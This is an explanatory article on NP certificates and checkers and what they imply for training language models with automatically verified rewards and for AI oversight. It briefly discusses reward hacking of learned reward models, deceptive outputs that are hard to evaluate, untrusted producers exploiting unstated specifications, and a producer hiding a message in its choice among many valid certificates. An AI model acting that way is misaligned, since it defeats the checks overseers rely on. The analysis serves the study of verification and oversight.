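# Checkable certificates in AI outputs: what the class NP explains about training with verifiable rewards

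## Checking an answer versus finding one: the class NP and training by automatic reward

NP is a class of problems in computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory computations need. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP when every correct "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. The definition sets no limit on how long it may take to find that evidence. In Sudoku, for example, anyone can confirm in a minute or two that a completed grid follows the rules, even if completing it took hours.

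Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method for training AI models, mostly large language models, also depends on checking. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have applied RLVR mainly to mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are relatively easy to set up.

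NP is the standard formal account of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, so it is a natural candidate for explaining why RLVR works so well on some tasks. Whether the explanation holds depends on what a check establishes, which the definition of NP specifies exactly.

### Certificates and checkers

An instance, written x, is the particular problem posed: one sudoku puzzle, say, or one logical formula. A problem is in NP when there is a program V and a fixed number k such that, for every instance x:

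x is a "yes" instance exactly when some string y, of length at most |x|^k, makes V(x, y) accept.

Here |x| is the length of x in symbols. V must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of its input. The string y is the certificate, or witness, and V is the checker, usually called a "verifier" in the literature. Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (posted 2022), the official problem statement of the Clay Mathematics Institute, gives essentially this definition. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older, equivalent definition in terms of imaginary machines that have more than one possible next move.

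The words "exactly when" contain two requirements. Completeness means that if the true answer for x is "yes", V accepts at least one certificate y. Soundness means that if the true answer is "no", V rejects every y. Soundness matters most when the outputs come from an AI model, because if V accepts y, the answer is "yes" whether y came from a lucky guess, a month of computation or an untrustworthy neural network.

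A rejection shows only that this particular y fails, and another might succeed. Establishing a "no" requires evidence that every y fails, and for many problems in NP nobody knows a short form of such evidence.

The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Take this formula:

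(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃)

One certificate is x₁ = true, x₂ = true, x₃ = false. The checker goes through the clauses in order. The first holds because x₁ is true, the second because x₂ is true, and the third because x₃ is false, so the checker accepts. If x₃ is true instead, all three parts of the last clause are false and the checker rejects the certificate, even though the formula is still satisfiable.

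A formula this small can be solved without a certificate, because three variables allow only eight assignments. Each clause rules out exactly one, which leaves five that work. But each additional variable doubles the number of assignments. With 100 variables there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking one assignment still takes only one pass through the clauses. With 400 clauses, that is 1,200 lookups, which an ordinary laptop finishes in far less than a second.

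### Deciding and finding

Strictly speaking, NP concerns only whether a certificate exists. Most people with a formula to satisfy or a timetable to fill want the certificate itself. Complexity theorists call the task of finding it the search problem.

For 3-SAT, deciding whether a solution exists and finding one are close to equivalent. Suppose someone had a fast program that answered only "satisfiable" or "not satisfiable". They could first run it on the formula above, and it would answer "satisfiable". They could then fix x₁ as true and test what remains, which is (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃). This is also satisfiable, so x₁ stays true. Fixing x₂ as true leaves only the requirement "not x₃", which is still satisfiable. Fixing x₃ as true makes the formula unsatisfiable, so x₃ must be false. The four answers together give the certificate: x₁ and x₂ true, x₃ false. A formula with 100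 variables takes 101 such questions. Stephen Cook notes that a reduction from finding to deciding exists for all the hardest problems in NP.

A fast way to decide whether a certificate exists is not known to give a fast way to find one for every problem in NP. For example, a whole number is composite if it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Any such divisor is a certificate, which a checker can verify with one division. A polynomial-time method can decide whether a number is composite without finding a divisor. Finding one is the problem of factoring, which Stephen Cook describes as unlikely to have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the RSA encryption scheme depends on its being hard. Similarly, when an AI model replies that a formula is satisfiable, a checker can confirm the answer by testing the satisfying assignment, but only if the reply includes one.

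### P versus NP, and a hypothesis that fell in October 2026

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate y and compute the answer directly. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P, that is, whether a computer can quickly decide every problem whose certificates it can quickly check.

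"Quickly" here means in polynomial time, which only roughly matches the ordinary meaning. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would count as polynomial, but no computer could run it even for n = 10. Complexity theorists accept the convention because polynomial-time algorithms for natural problems tend to be usable. Whether P equals NP is also a question about the worst case, so even if they differ, some algorithm could efficiently solve most instances that come up in practice.

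Much of the interest in NP centers on the NP-complete problems, which are the problems in NP that every other problem in NP translates into in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability and 3-SAT are NP-complete, and Richard Karp added some twenty more problems a year later. Many hundreds are now known, including many versions of scheduling and routing tasks that matter to industry. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. Nobody has found one after decades of effort, and most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, a survey of the autumn's results, noted that the problem was still open in early December 2026.

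Those results did change what researchers believe about 3-SAT. Trying every assignment takes 2^n attempts for n variables, which for 100 variables means 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a faster branching algorithm, published by Monien and Speckenmeyer in 1985. Its running time grows as φ^n, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables that is roughly 8 × 10^20 steps, or 25,000 years at the same speed, but the growth is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such growth is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), so better algorithms might lower the exponent but never below cn.

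On October 26, 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, sets out the result. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c, however small. OpenAI released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, for a slightly weaker bound that is enough to refute the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

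The fraction shrinks very slowly. As an illustration, if the constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for 100 variables is slightly above 100, which is no better than trying every assignment. The exponent falls to three quarters of n only at about 2^64 variables, far more than any formula will have in practice. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, called the refutation "still a theoretical result" in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, but added that it opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in many settings.

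The speed-up also doesn't extend to the rest of NP. Fortnow points out that the best algorithms for Subset Sum (do some of these numbers add up to a given target?) and the traveling salesman problem still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n time, respectively. Both problems can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the gain is lost. To speed up all of NP, a 3-SAT algorithm would need a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, including the square root and the tenth root, but the new algorithm's exponent is close to n.

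The hypothesis would have implied that P and NP differ, so its failure removes one possible route to an answer but leaves the question open. Another result from that autumn also leaves it open. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP from 1979. An internal Claude model found the proof, and a formal version of it passed Lean's automated check. The conjecture is that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers like the determinant but with every minus sign turned into a plus. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported, the paper states that it resolves the algebraic question and not the original one.

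Finding a certificate for 3-SAT is easier in principle than most of the field had assumed, though no polynomial-time method is known. The difficulty of checking one has not changed. A satisfying assignment would be equally good evidence even if P were proved equal to NP, because the definition of NP requires only that certificates be easy to check, whether or not they are hard to find.

### Training with an automatic check

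Researchers in reinforcement learning call a language model a policy because it assigns a probability to every output it could give to a prompt. RLVR repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The policy produces several outputs for each problem in a batch, an automatic check passes or fails each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the outputs that passed more probable and those that failed less probable. Algorithms differ in the formula they use for this adjustment. The check replaces the reward model used in earlier methods, a second neural network trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer.

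The name comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI. Reinforcement learning had long used rewards computed by a program, such as wins and losses in games. *Tülu 3* used them in the last stage of training a language model, after the model had learned to imitate example answers and then learned from preferences between answers. In this last stage, the model earned a reward only when a program confirmed that its output was correct. The training problems came from grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with precise constraints that a program can test.

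The gains were moderate and mostly where expected. Over this last stage, the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, improved from 59.9 to 67.3 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, rose from 94.2 to 95.5, with little room left to improve. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test that the stage did not train for, fell from 97.2 to 95.9.

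Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the check a much larger role. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from general pretraining to reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. The model produced 16 outputs for each question, and the algorithm scored each output relative to the others in its group. In mathematics, a rule compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed format such as a box, with the known correct one. In programming, a compiler and prepared test cases checked the code. A second reward, of equal weight, went to outputs that kept the reasoning and the answer between the proper markers, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

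During training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most frequent of many answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7 percent. The model's outputs also grew much longer, and it revisited earlier steps more often. DeepSeek-AI left learned reward models out of this training because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large runs, where the policy found outputs that scored well without being good. The company used them again in its main release, DeepSeek-R1, to score helpfulness and safety, which rules could not assess.

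DeepSeek's check in mathematics needed a stored answer that somebody already knew, whereas a checker for 3-SAT, a problem in NP, needs only the formula to check a proposed assignment.

### Evaluation, generation and the "verifier's law"

The idea that progress in AI might depend on recognizing good results predates language models. Stephen Cook observes that if P equaled NP in a practical way, computers could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, since formal proofs are easy to check. He says similar remarks apply to designing airplane wings, creating physical theories and composing music. In each case, the question is how far we can find an efficient algorithm to recognize a good result, which he calls a fundamental problem in artificial intelligence.

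Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems do what people intend), applied a related idea to oversight. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of fields. If so, people could let AI systems produce alignment research and concentrate on judging it. They could also train systems on increasingly hard tasks, because a person with an AI assistant would keep an advantage over a similarly capable AI whose work they were judging.

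Leike writes that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. If they do, the principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one is formally true for a large class of problems. He adds that experience with known algorithms for satisfiability, proof search and similar problems also supports the principle. The rest of his evidence is informal. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His most concrete figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps a thousand hours or more and reviewing one takes about twelve in total, yet two committees that judge the same paper agree on acceptance 77 percent of the time.

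Leike also lists cases where evaluating something is harder than producing it. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. He warns that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones, and he leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. He says his evidence doesn't prove that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but he thinks it points strongly in that direction.

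In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His argument is based on how neural networks learn, not on complexity theory. A fast, reliable check allows many training steps, each of which provides a lot of information about what worked.

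Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions to the same problem can be ranked from better to worse. He says that most popular AI benchmarks have the first four properties and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. They usually lack the fifth because each answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many problems still gives a graded score.

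Wei acknowledges that some tasks fit the law poorly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years even though proposing one takes a moment. People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of test cases does much the same for a programming exercise.

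His main illustration is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1, has all five properties. Wei argues that for an open scientific problem people want only the one solution, whereas in ordinary machine learning a model that did well on only one problem would count as a failure. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

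## What an AI output needs before it counts as a certificate

Wei's five properties describe how convenient a task is for training. One is that the check's verdict closely tracks quality, but such a check can still pass some wrong outputs. Wei also gives the example of the code for a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but finding out whether the site stores passwords safely requires an expert and much more time.

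The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic mathematics, formal proofs, unit tests for code, database lookups for factual questions and wins in games among the domains for RLVR. Only some of these checks involve a certificate in the sense of NP, and those that do support much stronger conclusions about an accepted output than the others.

### Five tests

The definition of NP translates into five tests for an AI output and whatever evidence comes with it.

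The user fixes the instance before the model answers, and the model cannot change it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a survey of programs that prove their own answers, warns of a common mistake in checking a sorting program, which is to confirm only that the output list is in order. The program may have changed the elements. Given 3, 1, 2, a faulty program could return 7, 8, 9 and pass. The survey recommends that the checker keep a private copy of the input or monitor every change to it. A model that writes the formal statement of the theorem it has to prove creates the same risk, since it can state an easier theorem.

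An AI output y counts as a certificate for a problem x only if a program can decide whether y is correct for x. Such a program is easy to write when y is a route through a network, but nobody has one that decides whether a eulogy is moving.

The evidence must be short relative to x. Suppose a model outputs the claim that no route through a network of 20 points visits every point exactly once. A list of every possible order of the points, with a missing link named for each, would prove this, but the list would have about 2.4 × 10^18 entries.

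Checking a certificate takes little computation. McConnell and colleagues add that a user should find it easy to see why an accepted certificate proves the answer. This requirement rules out a complete record of the program's computation. Anyone can replay the record, but it proves the answer only if the program is correct, which is what the user doubted. A language model's written reasoning has a similar weakness. It shows how the model arrived at an answer, but it supports the answer only as far as a reader can check the individual steps.

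The check is sound against any producer, honest or dishonest. A low measured error rate is a weaker guarantee because it describes only the outputs that were measured. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes bounds that hold for every strategy of the producer from average errors over a distribution of tasks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that when a second language model does the checking near the limit of its competence, it can reject valid arguments and miss flaws in bad ones.

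Completeness is missing from this list because a user who already holds an accepted certificate doesn't need it. McConnell and colleagues illustrate this with bipartite networks, whose points can be colored red or green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. A valid coloring proves that a network is bipartite. A closed loop with an odd number of links proves that it is not, because the colors would have to alternate around the loop and would clash where it closes. Every non-bipartite network contains such a loop, but a user who has been given one doesn't need that theorem to confirm that the network isn't bipartite.

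### The specification gap

V tests a relation that somebody wrote down. The relation people want may be different, and often nobody has written it down in full. The specification gap is the difference between the two.

In the sorting example, the programmer can easily close the gap by also requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input. The gap is harder to close for a school timetable. If the school asks only that no room or teacher be double-booked, it may receive a timetable in which one teacher works eight hours without a break, and that timetable is still a valid certificate for the problem as stated. The stated conditions can also exclude outputs that people would have liked. For example, if the school forbids teachers to change buildings during the day, it may rule out the only timetable with free afternoons.

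Soundness concerns only the relation that V tests. An untrusted producer cannot get a timetable with a double-booked room past a sound checker, but it can exploit anything the school forgot to specify.

### Witnesses and answer keys

In some tasks, the output is itself the certificate. One example is finding a Hamiltonian path, which is a route along the links of a network that visits every point exactly once. To check a proposed path through 50 points, a program confirms that the list has 50 entries without repeats and that the network has a link between each of the 49 pairs of consecutive entries.

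In other cases, the output includes a witness. For the question "Is this theorem true?", the answer is a single word and the witness is a formal proof. If the checker rejects the proof, the theorem may still be true. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) concludes that a training reward based only on the checker's verdict must be the same for a failed proof of a true statement and a bluff about a false one, because the checker rejects both. To reward them differently, the trainer must already know which statements are true.

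Most RLVR in mathematics relies on that kind of prior knowledge, because the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, as DeepSeek's did. The training objective in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* contains the term verify(y, y*), where y* is the stored correct answer.

An answer key is not an NP certificate, because the program compares the output with the key without using the problem. If the key holds 204, the program accepts 204 whatever the question was. We believe 204 is correct because of the work of whoever solved the problem earlier, and any mistake in that work passes into the reward. A key also covers only a finite list of problems, whereas the definition of NP requires one program V that works for every instance, however large. Any finite list is trivial in complexity theory, since a program can store all the answers and look them up.

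*Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post on RLVR, calls the answer key "privileged information" and argues that without it, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving the problem. A checker would need the derivation, and the final number contains very little of it. The key is available during training, but someone who later gives the model a new problem has nothing to compare its answer with.

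Some answers to math problems serve as their own certificates, but others don't. If a problem asks for positive whole numbers with x² − 61y² = 1, anyone can check the answer x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980 by substituting it into the equation. Substitution can't check an answer to how many ways there are to tile a floor, because that answer is only a number.

Many other checks are falsifiers, which can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. McConnell and colleagues describe an old one, casting out nines, which appears in al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. To check that 23 × 47 = 1081, one adds the digits of each number until a single digit remains. The factors reduce to 5 and 2, and their product, 10, reduces to 1. The result 1081 also reduces to 1, so it passes. The wrong result 1091 reduces to 2 and fails. But the wrong result 1801 passes, because swapping digits doesn't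 change their sum.

Unit tests for code work the same way. They check conditions that every correct program must meet. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that a failure is therefore evidence of an error, while a pass means only that the tests found none. A weak set of tests can miss many errors.

A failing test does certify that the program is wrong. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) describes this asymmetry in tools that verify whether a program has a required property. Most of them output a counterexample if the property fails, a "certificate of badness" that anyone can replay, but no evidence if it holds. The paper proposes that the tool also generate a proof when the property holds, which serves as a "certificate of goodness".

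The table applies the tests to eight tasks. It has no column for whether the instance was fixed in advance, because the user has done this in every row.

| Task | Can a program decide correctness? | Short evidence? | Cheap check? | Sound against any producer? | What the check amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Hamiltonian path | Yes | Yes, the path | Yes | Yes | Certificate |
| Find an input that crashes a program within a set number of steps | Yes | Yes, the input | Yes, one run | Yes | Certificate |
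| Prove a formal theorem in Lean | Yes, for a given proof | If a short proof exists | Usually | Yes, for the formal statement | Certificate |
| Show that no Hamiltonian path exists | Yes, but slowly | None known in general | No | Yes, if the search is exhaustive | No known certificate |
| Solve a competition problem with a numerical answer | Only with the stored answer | No, only the answer | Yes | Only if the key is right | Answer key |
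| Answer a factual question | Only with the database entry | No, only the answer | Yes | Only if the entry is right | Answer key |
| Write a program that passes a test suite | Only for the tested inputs | No | Usually | No | Falsifier |
| Write an essay that a language model will grade | No | No | Yes | No | Estimate of quality |

### Producing evidence that a checker accepts

A model can have a method for solving a problem and still fail to produce a certificate. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 100 tasks in which the model had to satisfy a checking program. Thirty-six of the tasks came from six problems in NP and required the model to submit a single certificate. Averaged over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 25 of these and GPT-5.6 Terra in about 20.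 The researchers kept only tasks that Sol could complete when given the solution method and that at least one weaker model failed, so the scores don't estimate success on NP problems in general.

Another 40 tasks used interactive proofs, a generalization of NP in which the evidence is a conversation. One task is to determine whether two networks differ, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short certificate for such a difference in general, so the checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the producer which network the shuffled copy came from. If the two differ, a sufficiently powerful producer can always tell. If they are the same, the producer can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is 2^-23, about one in eight million, and Shu and colleagues required every protocol to accept a false claim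 with at most that probability.

A conversation of this kind convinces only the checker that made the secret choices. Someone who later reads the transcript cannot rule out that the two sides agreed on the answers beforehand, whereas anyone can recheck an NP certificate.

Sol passed 21 of the 40 interactive tasks on average and Terra about 9. Among the failures examined, eight by Sol and seven by Terra occurred even though the model had identified the right method. Errors in following the protocol or using the tools affected 45 percent of Terra's runs.

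### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

Software engineers relied on certificates from untrusted producers long before language models existed. A certifying algorithm, in the sense of McConnell and colleagues, takes an input x and returns an answer y with a witness w, and a separate checker examines all three. The user has to trust only the checker, which is often a much smaller program. In LEDA, a library of algorithms, the module that finds the largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs in a network has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26.

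The method guards against more than bugs. McConnell and colleagues note that a phone can check an answer from a fast remote server even if the server's software is untrustworthy or the connection is noisy. If someone has tampered with the program but its output passes the check, the answer is still correct. The check doesn't depend on how the answer was produced, so a language model can replace the server without any change to the checker.

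Unlike NP's definition, the survey's does not require the length of the witness and the time for checking it to be polynomial. Some colleagues had suggested adding both limits, but the survey leaves them out because a certifying algorithm has to justify its "no" answers as well as its "yes" answers. With the limits, the method would apply only to yes-or-no problems that have short certificates for both answers, and it would exclude useful work on NP-complete optimization problems. Certifying algorithms remain an active field. At a 2025 meeting on the subject, *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) presented witnesses that software verification tools can output alongside their verdicts.

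Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied certificates to untrusted programs. The kernel of an operating system can gain speed by running small programs that users supply, but because the kernel has full access to the machine, a faulty or malicious program could do great damage. In their scheme, proof-carrying code, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it.

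Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes how a supplier can prove to a recipient that a program is safe. The supplier annotates each loop in the program with a condition that holds on every pass. A fixed procedure combines the program, these conditions and the safety policy into one logical formula. If the formula is true, the program is safe. The supplier proves the formula, which may take hard work or human help. The recipient recomputes the formula from the program it received and checks that the attached proof establishes it, so the supplier cannot pass the check by proving an easier formula.

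If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the recipient will usually reject it, and any altered version that passes the check is still safe. Once a program passes, the recipient can run it without further checks. Necula reports that network traffic filters written this way ran ten times faster than equivalent filters that the kernel interpreted step by step.

### What a certificate leaves open

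A certificate shows only that one output is correct. McConnell and colleagues stress that an accepted witness shows that the program worked on this input, but the next input may still expose a bug. Similarly, if an AI model has produced a thousand accepted proofs, its record may be a good reason to expect another valid proof, but that evidence is statistical, and the certificates add nothing to it.

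A certificate also establishes only the stated property. Necula's main example is a function that adds up the integers in a list. The safety policy requires the function to accept a list of the right type, read only permitted memory and return an integer. A function that always returned 0 without reading the list would satisfy the same policy, and its safety proof would be shorter.

The stated property can be something other than correctness. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions two examples. A "proof of inference" certifies that an output came from a given model, so it can be valid even when the output is wrong. A "proof of learning" certifies that a model was trained on certain data with certain settings.

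If an instance has several valid certificates, the producer chooses among them. The three-clause formula in the previous section has five satisfying assignments, and the checker accepts any of them. The class UP covers problems with a checker that accepts at most one certificate per instance, but most practical constraint problems allow many. Suppose that 40 variables in a large formula can take either value without affecting the result. The producer then has 2^40 valid certificates to choose from, enough to hide a five-character message. In a timetable, the producer's choice can also determine who is assigned Friday afternoons.

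Users can narrow the choice by adding constraints, which closes part of the specification gap. They could also demand one particular certificate, such as the first in alphabetical order. But then the producer would have to show that no earlier assignment works, and nobody knows how to give a short proof of that in general.

### Missing information and missing computation

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a different account of verifiability and maps it onto complexity classes. The account starts from how far a prompt determines the right output. Some uncertainty may remain because the prompt leaves out facts that somebody could supply, which Majumdar calls resolvable context, C_r. The rest comes from matters of taste that have no fixed value. In symbols:

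1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

R* is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes. The resolvable gap δ_r is the share that the missing facts would remove, and the subjective gap δ_u is the share that would remain even with those facts.

A task is fully verifiable if both gaps are zero, as in Majumdar's examples of arithmetic, formal proofs and code with complete specifications. These tasks correspond to P. Factual questions and medical diagnosis are ideally verifiable, because further facts would close the gap. They correspond to NP, with C_r as the certificate. Creative writing is unverifiable because δ_u is above zero, and it corresponds to problems without an efficient checker. Majumdar cautions that the analogy is structural and "not a formal equivalence", since even a task whose prompt determines the output may be intractable to compute.

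A 3-SAT formula contains everything that determines whether it is satisfiable. If verifiability depended only on whether facts were missing or taste was involved, 3-SAT would count as fully verifiable and be grouped with P, although it is NP-complete. The same is true of formal proofs, even though finding one can be extremely hard. A computer with unlimited time could work out a satisfying assignment from the formula alone, so a certificate saves computation but adds no information. A patient's blood test does add information, because no amount of computation could recover it from a question that leaves it out.

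A supplied fact also lacks a certificate's soundness. Suppose the question is who chaired a committee in 1974, and the context is a line from the minutes. A program can check that the answer agrees with the minutes, but it will accept a wrong answer if the minutes are wrong. In NP, no certificate can make V accept a "no" instance. Context is a certificate only if a program can check it against the question itself. Otherwise it works more like an answer key, and the user has to trust its source.

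Majumdar supports the mapping with two propositions about rewards. Proposition 14 states that if δ_u is zero and a polynomial-time checker V exists, the reward contains no noise from subjective disagreement. The set of correct outputs is the same for every evaluator, so the reward depends only on the prompt and the output, whereas human raters with different tastes would score the same output differently. This is an advantage of automatic checks, but the proof treats whatever V accepts as correct, so a checker with a wide specification gap is equally free of disagreement.

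According to Proposition 15, no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate if δ_u is above zero. Such a checker takes only the prompt and the output as input, so the set of outputs it accepts for a given prompt is fixed. If evaluators disagree about which outputs are acceptable, the checker must be wrong for at least one of them. This argument works for poems that some readers accept and others reject, but it fails when taste affects only which of several acceptable outputs a person writes. For example, suppose each person asked to satisfy the three-clause formula picks a favorite among its five solutions. The output then depends on taste, but checking the clauses is still perfectly accurate. Majumdar says elsewhere that outputs with the same function should count as equivalent. The proposition needs that reading, which removes the counterexample.

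### Is checking always easier than producing?

Leike's case for optimism about oversight relied partly on the belief that, for a large class of problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. Alignment researchers disagree about how widely this holds. One objection is that NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so comparing other problems to NP cannot show that checking is easy in general.

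Some tasks are easy to do even though checking the output is impossible in general. Suppose the task is to write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. A program that prints one word and ends is a correct answer, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

Defenders of the principle reply that people who delegate work rarely have to judge the hard cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high may receive one of 6.000001 inches, which would take precise instruments to measure, but they can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if a submitted program halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, the user can ask for a simpler one. Everyday experience also supports the principle, since people often catch fraud with much less effort than it took to commit.

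Critics answer that this assumes a cooperative producer. An adversary searches for outputs that fool both the checker and the user, so the user may never realize that an output should be sent back. Reviewing a paper is quick partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. Showing that software has no security flaws is much harder than writing software that happens to have none.

The defenders concede that a flaw can be hard to find, but they point out that a correct claim about a flaw is usually easy to confirm. In contests for code with hidden malicious behavior, laypeople can often recognize the trick soon after someone explains it. AI systems could therefore help by searching for flaws and reporting them. People could check each reported flaw, as they can check the crashing input in the table. These checks would not show whether unreported flaws remain, and critics add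 that people would seldom notice the cases in which a flaw is hard to recognize even with an explanation.

Part of the disagreement disappears if both sides compare the same task. In the halting example, the producer chooses the program, which is the instance x, while the checker must handle every program. In NP, the comparison is between finding y for a given x and checking y for that same x. Then checking never has to be harder than solving, for the same reason that every problem in P is also in NP.

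The user can also require the producer to supply evidence. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard for anyone else to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer includes the primes, a program can quickly check that both are prime and that they multiply to the given number. A program that halts can come with a proof that it does, which may be as simple as the observation that it contains no loops or recursive calls. A step-by-step record of the run is also evidence, but no computable function of the program's length bounds the length of the record, so it fails the requirement that a certificate be short.

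Requiring the producer to supply a proof with each program protects the user from a deceptive producer, but it also means rejecting some good programs for which the producer cannot find a proof. That may be a small loss for someone who can use any program that works. The requirement offers little help to someone who has to judge a particular program whose author is unknown or refuses to explain it.

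## Constraint problems: checkable solutions, optimality and claims that no solution exists

A constraint problem asks for an object, such as a timetable, a coloring or a route, that meets stated conditions. A program can test the object against the conditions, so a solution is its own certificate. Several research groups have turned such problems into training material for language models.

### A Hamiltonian path as a training problem

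In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) trained language models on RLVE-Gym, their collection of 400 kinds of automatically generated problems. In one kind, the model must find a Hamiltonian path through a network of one-way links.

The generator sets the number of points, N, at d + 3, where d is a difficulty level that rises as the model improves. It draws a random order of the points and links each point to the next, which guarantees that at least one path exists. Then it adds more links at random. With d = 2, it might draw the order 3, 0, 4, 1, 2, create the links 3→0, 0→4, 4→1 and 1→2, and then add 0→2, 4→3 and 2→0. The model receives the number of points and the seven links, but not the order, and must end its answer with a single line of five numbers.

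The checker reads that line. Anything other than a list of whole numbers earns −1, and a list that omits or repeats a point earns −0.5. For every other list the checker counts x, the number of consecutive pairs that the network really links, and the reward is

(x / (N − 1))^5

The list 3, 0, 2, 4, 1 fails only at the step from 2 to 4, so x is 3 and the reward is (3/4)^5, or about 0.24. Only a complete path earns 1. The list 1, 2, 0, 4, 3 is also a complete path and earns 1, even though it isn't the generator's original path, because the checker tests only the links. Partial credit gives the model something to improve on during training, but a route with a missing link is not a valid certificate.

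Other environments in RLVE-Gym work the same way. For Sudoku, the generator starts from a completed grid and blanks out cells, and the checker tests the model's answer against the rules. For integration, the generator picks a function, differentiates it and asks the model for a function with that derivative. The checker only has to differentiate the model's answer, which is routine, whereas even specialized software can fail to integrate an arbitrary expression.

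Many of the 400 environments have no certificate, though. In the sorting environment, the checker runs a sorting program and compares its output with the model's, position by position. In another, the task is to count the permutations with a certain property, and the checker computes the number itself. In both cases a program makes the answer key on demand, which works because only the environment, not the model, is allowed to run code.

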